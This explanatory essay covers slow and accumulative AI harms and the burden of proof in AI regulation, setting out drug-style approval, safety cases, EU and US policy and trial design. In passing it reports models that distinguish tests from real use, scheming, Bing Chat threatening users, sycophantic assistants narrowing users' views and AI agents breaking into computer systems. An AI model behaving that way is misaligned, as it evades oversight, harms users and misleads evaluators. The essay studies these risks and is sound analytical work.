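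A better study would give randomly chosen workplaces or schools an AI tool a year or two before others, and regularly test everyone in both groups while they are not using it. Such studies are becoming harder to run because participants who are supposed to go without AI can use it on their own phones, and there may soon be no group without AI to compare with.

### Accumulative risk

Some researchers worry less about individual skills than about the combined effect of many AI systems on a whole society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An *accumulative* catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would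 once have survived.

Her scenario combines problems that already exist in milder forms. AI makes it easier to manipulate people, break into computer systems and watch citizens. As these problems grow, people trust one another and their institutions less, and governments find it harder to respond. Then something like a large cyberattack on power grids sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. The damage is so great because each of the earlier problems had made the others harder to fix.

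Several modest changes can combine to produce a large increase in risk. Suppose that a crisis becomes a disaster only if four independent safeguards all fail, and that each fails 10% of the time. The chance of disaster is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If AI doubles each failure rate to 20%, the chance becomes 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. Four teams that each studied one safeguard would report that its failure rate had doubled, while the chance of disaster had grown sixteenfold. If the safeguards also began to fail together, perhaps because they all relied on the same AI model, the chance would be higher still.

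Kasirzadeh's hypothesis predicts that disruptions in one area will make those in other areas worse, and that societies will recover more slowly from shocks of similar size. For example, a wave of forged videos before an election should make people less likely to follow official instructions in a later emergency. The hypothesis would be weakened if problems stayed separate, or if institutions adapted so that each new attack did less damage than the last. Banks, for instance, have often responded to new kinds of fraud with better security.

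A society can look stable until a shock arrives, so a defender of the hypothesis would need to predict which measure of resilience will get worse and by how much. One such measure is how long hospitals take to restore services after a cyberattack.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues propose a different mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to take people's needs into account. In their account, this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and people never suddenly lose control of one.

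Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster may lose business to one that hands those decisions to AI, even if the managers of both would prefer to keep people in charge. The effects also spread between institutions. If companies earn most of their income without human workers, governments come to rely on taxing those companies, which can then press for laws that suit them. Citizens might want to resist, but they would have less bargaining power and might rely on AI to learn what was happening.

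Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil rather than from its citizens' work has less reason to educate or listen to them, and many such governments have done neither. But Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil, and remained one. Its case suggests that people can keep control if their institutions are already strong. Pensioners are another counterexample, since most no longer work but they still have considerable political influence in many countries.

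The hypothesis predicts that as AI spreads, workers' share of national income will fall, governments will draw less of their revenue from people's earnings, and officials will hand over decisions they can no longer check. It also predicts that public policy will gradually respond less to what voters want. This last prediction is the most important, because people could lose their jobs and much of their share of income without losing power if governments taxed AI companies and spent the money as voters wished. The hypothesis would also lose support if AI mostly made workers more productive and their wages rose with output.

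These measures change slowly and for many reasons. Workers' share of income had already fallen in several rich countries before modern AI, so a further fall would on its own be weak evidence that AI was the cause. A stronger test would compare industries or regions that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and check whether people in the early group had lost influence as well as income.

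The experiments by Liu and colleagues are only loosely connected to gradual disempowerment, although they present them as cognitive evidence for it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even if workers kept all their skills, because employers could still find AI cheaper. People could also become worse at fractions without losing any control over their government. Lost skills might make disempowerment harder to reverse, but the experiments do not test whether it is happening.

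Daron Acemoglu and colleagues published a mathematical model in 2026 that links individuals and society more closely. In their model, people who work things out for themselves also add to the knowledge that everyone else relies on. If AI gives accurate advice, each person has less reason to make that effort, and under some conditions the shared knowledge shrinks. Each person's choice to use AI is sensible, and the loss appears only when those choices are combined. Riva and colleagues point out that this is a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet observed in a real organisation.

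Researchers observed a milder effect of the same kind in an experiment on story writing. Ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more similar to each other. Anyone who judged the stories one at a time would have seen only the improvement.

### Why checking single answers can miss the harm

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about a single user who talks to an AI assistant many times. Developers usually test safety by checking whether individual answers are acceptable. But a series of acceptable answers can have a bad effect, just as a social media feed can give someone a very narrow view of the world even if no post in it breaks the rules.

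In one example, a person keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges his distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many conversations, it may learn which explanations he accepts, and he may stop considering others. If he describes 20 quarrels in a year, a friend who takes his side 60% of the time would challenge him eight times, while an assistant that takes his side 95% of the time would challenge him once. A reviewer who read any one of the assistant's replies might find nothing wrong with it.

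Li and colleagues hypothesize that this effect could be stronger with AI than with social media, though they have not claimed to show it. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new reply to a user's latest objection. It may also remember what the user said last month, and the user may consult it about work, health and relationships.

The way developers train AI systems is one reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Denton and colleagues explain that training relies heavily on people's immediate ratings of answers. A reply that makes someone feel understood tends to get a good rating, whether or not a hundred such replies would be good for them. No part of the training measures how people are doing a year later.

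The direct evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking repeatedly with a flattering AI over three weeks changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. In a four-week study by Cathy Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Research on social media has the same difficulty telling cause from effect.

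Researchers could test this by randomly varying one feature, such as whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and following people for months. If people whose assistant had a memory became no more dependent on it, and no less willing to consider other views, than people whose assistant had none, that would count against the mechanism Li and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues accept that such studies cost more than checking answers and might delay useful products, so they would require less evidence for a tool that does one isolated task than for a permanent personal adviser.

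Following people's conversations for months also creates a privacy risk, because researchers or companies would have to keep a detailed record of what users confide. Li and colleagues would limit what is collected and how long it is kept. These limits protect users but make the slowest changes harder to detect, since a company that deletes conversations after three months cannot compare how someone reasons now with how they reasoned two years ago.

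## Who should have to prove what about AI deployment

Companies can sell AI assistants for years without running studies like these. Some people want AI regulated like a new drug, so that the public could use a system only after its developer had shown that it was safe.

### The case for drug-style approval

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors called in *Wired* for algorithms to go through trials like those for new drugs, because they were concerned about a slow harm, the effect of social media feeds on how people behave. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made the same comparison in May 2026, but he was worried about sudden harm, after the AI company Anthropic's model Mythos had raised fears of cyberattacks. He said that future models might reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according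 to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for government approval of the most advanced models. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and approval works well in industries where people tolerate very little risk. Developers also build these models in similar stages, so a regulator could check each stage. The argument about incentives applies too, because a company that is already free to sell an assistant has little reason to pay for a five-year study that might show the product makes people worse at their jobs.

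Opponents draw the opposite lesson from drug approval. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA has held back promising medicines and that a similar system would hold back AI. Some patients did die because approval was slow, but economists have measured the harm from delay much better for drugs than anyone has for AI.

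### How an AI assistant differs from a drug

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a drug company tests a fixed compound, while AI developers keep changing their systems through updates and retraining. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes many medical AI trials as tests of "moving targets". The developer of an AI assistant would probably replace the underlying model several times during a five-year study.

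Frequent updates to AI products are a smaller obstacle to testing than they seem. Researchers can give randomly chosen schools access to an assistant, whichever model it runs on, and so test the regularly updated service that schools actually buy. Regulators also have ways to handle changing products. They approve new strains for the flu vaccine each year without requiring another large trial, and the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned updates in advance and how they will test them. But both arrangements assume that the changes are modest. A study of pupils who asked a chatbot for answers might reveal little about pupils whose AI agents do the whole assignment.

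A drug also has a stated use, and so do many AI tools in medicine. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* counts 8,532 registered trials related to AI, so researchers can run trials of AI when they know what it is for. But a general assistant might help one person with tax law and another with a divorce, and its developer can't test every use.

A regulator could instead require evidence for the uses a company advertises. Li and colleagues propose that developers state which groups of people, product versions and follow-up periods their evidence covers. A company that sells an assistant as a companion would need evidence about people who use it over a long period, but would not have to rule out every possible long-term harm. This requirement would miss uses that companies don't advertise, and pupils will use a general assistant as a tutor even if its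 developer doesn't advertise it as one.

AI developers can measure exposure more accurately than drug companies can. Their servers can record every conversation, whereas patients in a drug trial may forget to take their pills and not admit it. But users choose how much they use AI, which makes it hard to compare heavy users fairly with light ones.

The hardest problem is finding people who do not use the product. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI, its maker, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all at its developer conference in September 2026. Most people do not take a drug meant for a particular illness, but so many may soon use a popular assistant that researchers will have only unusual people to compare its users with.

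Some difficulties with AI have no counterpart in medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A drug's chemistry, by contrast, is the same in a trial as outside it. A manufacturer can also withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

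### Staged release in medicine

Hospitals could introduce AI in stages, much as companies test drugs. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out such a plan:

1. Developers test each tool on its own, including how often it makes unsafe recommendations.
2. The hospital runs it in "silent deployment", in which the tool processes real cases but nobody acts on its output.
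3. Clinicians use it in a trial while keeping the final decision.
4. The hospital monitors it afterwards, with triggers agreed in advance for suspending or retiring it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar silent stage, called shadow deployment, for high-risk uses of language models when a full randomised trial is not feasible. This is a good way to find wrong answers without endangering patients. But it cannot detect deskilling or any other effect on staff, because doctors who never see the tool's advice go on practising as before.

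The last stage, monitoring after deployment, matters most for slow harm. Companies often neglect it, even in medicine, where the drug comparison fits AI best. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

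### Risks too small to stop any one product

Approving AI systems one at a time also misses harms that come from many systems together. In a commentary on AI and the precautionary principle, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that each new deployment may bring considerable benefits and add too little risk to justify precaution, even though all the deployments together may be dangerous enough to justify it.

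Suppose a regulator blocks any system with at least a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, and each new system adds an independent chance of 0.01%. The regulator would approve every system, and after 1,000 approvals the chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A fishery has the same problem when each boat's catch is harmless by itself but the fleet's total catch does harm.

Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge one deployment or all of them together. She suggests monitoring the resilience of whole systems, as central banks do when they test whether banks could survive a sudden shock. For AI, a government could test whether hospitals would still be able to treat patients if a widely used model failed for a week. Such a test would reveal a shared weakness that no developer could find by testing its own product.

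### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, similarly warns that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it.

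The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Its chapter on human autonomy illustrates the dilemma, because it notes that long-term evidence is lacking and then relies on short studies. It cites the Polish colonoscopy study as showing that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6%. The detection rate actually fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level, and a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

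The chapter also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. But without a baseline or a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them would have been just as lonely, or as attached to something else, if they had never used ChatGPT.

### Whether demands for evidence serve delay

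*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments demand too much evidence before regulating AI, they will systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms, such as crude insults in a model's output, are also much easier to measure than others, such as subtle bias in how the model describes people. And technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence.

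Casper and colleagues compare current calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's methods: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

Green's remark applies to whichever side has to supply the proof. Drug law also demands scientific proof, and that requirement delays the company's product. The tobacco comparison cannot show that a particular demand for evidence is insincere, or that the suspected harm is real. Opponents of regulation were wrong about cigarettes, but people were right to ask for better evidence about mobile phones and brain cancer.

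Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about *what* developers may do with AI from rules about *how* they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a "what" rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a "how" rule. They accept that limited scientific knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

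Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Unless companies are required to keep records, they have a reason to avoid writing dangers down, since lawyers can use the documents against them. One measure especially relevant to slow harm would require developers to monitor the effects of their systems after release and report on them regularly. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union fully required this.

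They answer the objection about cost by noting that large developers have already promised to do some of these things, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for registration and paperwork, but a weaker one for a study that follows people for five years. A reporting duty also reveals only what a company has looked for, so a developer that never tests whether its users are losing skills can truthfully report that it knows of no such problem.

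### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against broad restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base an estimate on. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

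Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as growing inequality and the erosion of trust matter much more than a sudden takeover by machines. But they consider approval in advance a poor way to deal with AI, since its risks are difficult to identify before people use it. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from harms and recover from them, wherever they come from.

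In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for it, especially when it restricts companies whose tools other people misuse. They point out that the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it later abandoned, would have held back online banking and shopping.

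This objection has less force against a restriction on slow harm. If an assistant makes people worse at their work through ordinary use, the harm doesn't depend on a third party committing a crime, as it does when someone uses an AI model to break into a bank.

Most of their examples of resilience, such as fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA, also deal with attacks that people would notice. Resilience to slow harm needs different preparation. The US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to give pilots more practice at flying by hand. Similarly, a hospital whose AI makes radiation planning 15% faster could have staff do one plan in ten without it. The time saved would fall only from 15% to 13.5%. The staff would keep practising, and the hospital could see whether they were getting slower at planning without the AI. This would be worth doing even if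 the harm were small, and it would not require anyone to prove anything first.

Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work, but both sides want transparency, reports of harm, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people actually use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would even judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the government may restrict a product while that evidence is coming in.

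### Consensus before superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took a much stricter position in an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably.

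The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, makes a ban the default, and sets a standard so high that a substantial minority of scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Such a standard, like Hans Jonas's advice to heed the worse forecast, can be reasonable when a mistake might end human life. It would be far too strict for a homework assistant, and the statement does not apply it to one. The statement therefore leaves open who should have to prove what about the AI that people already use.

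### Safety cases

Developers could meet a burden of proof with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore platform operators in the 1990s. The operator states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge a specific step instead of arguing about whether the whole system feels safe.

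The best-known safety cases for AI deal with sudden or catastrophic harm. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) explain how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example by showing that it is incapable of causing one or that safeguards would stop it. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help to cyberattackers, and Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2024) did the same for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. None of these covers deskilling, dependence or any other harm that builds up through ordinary use.

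A safety case for slow harm would need a different kind of evidence. The developer of an AI tutor might claim that after two years, pupils who use it score no more than 0.05 standard deviations lower on unaided tests than pupils who don't. An equivalence test could support or refute that claim. The developer would also have to argue that two years is long enough and that the tests measure the skills at risk. Someone who suspected a slower harm could then dispute the argument for two years.

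### Where European law puts the burden

The EU's AI Act puts much of the work on companies when a system is "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants or grades exams. Before selling one, a company must assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, document how the system works, and provide for human oversight. In most cases the company judges for itself whether it has met the requirements. The company must also monitor the system after it goes on sale.

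These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The United States similarly places a lighter burden on older chemicals and dietary supplements than on newer ones.

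The high-risk categories also fit slow harm poorly, because they mainly cover systems that make or influence decisions about people. Software that marks a pupil's essay is high-risk, but a general chatbot that writes the essay usually isn't. Yet the chatbot seems more likely to stop the pupil learning to write. Companies must keep a high-risk system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. If they delete the logs after six months, researchers cannot use them to study changes that take years.

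Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate serious risks to society, but they don't need approval before release. The accompanying code of practice requires them to consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to look for other risks of similar importance. As under the EU's chemicals law, the company must produce evidence, and the authorities must justify any restriction.

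EU law limits how much evidence regulators can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that a required test must provide useful information about the risk, must be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, a model that can't exploit a software flaw the testers have pointed out is unlikely to find and exploit a hidden one.

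This works for dangerous abilities, but it could give false reassurance about slow harm. A cheap one-week trial might find no loss of skill because the loss takes years to build up. No short test is as effective as a long study in that case, so the rule that regulators must choose the lighter burden does not automatically exclude the long study. The regulator would still have to show that the study was worth its cost.

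### Where American policy puts the burden

The technology industry and others in the White House resisted Hassett's idea of drug-style approval, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the government up to a month to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Developers may choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

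The government's later actions made that choice look less voluntary. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, and Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the rule any other way. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes drug-style approval for AI, but he argues that a formal system would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. His criticism is sound whatever one thinks of approval, because a company can't meet a burden of proof if nobody tells it the standard.

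On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that the deadline for both was 31 December, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but such a check will reveal slow harm only if those procedures include looking for it.

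The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress, goes further. According to EY, an accounting and consulting firm, it would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo outside audits and produce transparency and incident reports. Incident reports suit harms that happen on a particular day, but they would miss a doctor becoming slightly worse at finding tumours each month, because there is no single incident to report.

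On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Slow harm could hardly ever meet that test. In 1948, the cancers that DES would cause were almost twenty years away, so they were not imminent. Childhood lead exposure lowered Americans' IQs by hundreds of millions of points in total, but no single month's petrol sales posed a catastrophic risk.

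After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said that some of the wording in the part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The statement did not cover the test of imminence. The override also matters for slow harm, because state laws on how companies deploy AI may be the only ones that address it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws on developing models but let states keep regulating their use.

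Courts could also shift part of the burden after an injury. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes holding companies responsible for harm from advanced AI even if they took every reasonable precaution, as American courts already do for blasting with dynamite. His examples are AI agents that broke into other companies' computer systems. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is the hardest part when the harm is slow.

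### What a study of slow harm would cost

Suppose an AI tutor gradually makes pupils worse at reading without help, by 0.02 standard deviations a year. After five years the loss is 0.1, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

pupils in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of proof and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.1, *n* is about 1,570.

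Researchers would have to assign whole schools to use the tutor or go without, since classmates share their tools. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so each additional pupil from a school adds less information. If the researchers test *m* pupils per school, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in scores is between schools, they need 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many pupils as they would if they assigned pupils individually. With 100 pupils per school and *ρ* at 0.15, they need about 16 times as many, or 249 schools in each group.

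If researchers test pupils before the tutor arrives, they can adjust for existing differences and use a much smaller sample. When the correlation between earlier and later scores is *r*, both within and between schools, the sample needed is 1 − *r*² of the size required without the earlier test. With *r* at 0.8, that is 36%.

| Study | Schools needed in each group |
|---|---|
| **Five years, no baseline** | 249 |
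| **Five years, with a baseline** | 90 |
| **Five years, with a baseline, but 40% of the comparison pupils use AI tutors anyway** | 249 |
| **One year, with a baseline** | 2,240 |

At £20 a test, two rounds in 180 schools would cost £720,000, while a single round in 498 schools would cost £996,000, so the baseline saves £276,000. The difficulty is that someone has to choose what to measure before anyone knows what the harm will be, and then measure it before the product spreads. It is largely too late to do this for chatbots, although old exam results and hospital records can sometimes serve as a baseline. Researchers could still take baselines before schools adopt the next kind of AI tool.

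The comparison group has to go without the tutor for as long as the harm takes to appear. A *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every school eventually gets the tutor, in random order, can arrange this. If the last schools wait only a year, the expected difference is 0.02 standard deviations, and the study needs 25 times as many schools as it would if they waited five years. If they wait five years and the tutor turns out to be good, pupils in 90 schools will have missed its benefits, but that is a much smaller loss than if the whole country had waited.

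Pupils in the comparison group may also use AI at home. If 40% of them use it as much as pupils with the tutor, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, and the study needs almost three times as many schools, which cancels the reduction gained from the baseline. Where nearly everyone already uses AI, developers could instead randomly assign users to a version that offers hints or one that offers answers. Such a trial is easy to run because nobody has to go without AI, but it can show only which version is worse, and both could be harmful.

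Long follow-up requires more pupils as well as more tests. If 10% of pupils leave the study each year, only 59% remain after five years, so researchers would have to start with about 170 pupils per school to finish with 100. If the tutor stays on sale in the meantime, pupils who used it throughout will have lost 0.1 standard deviations by the time the results come out.
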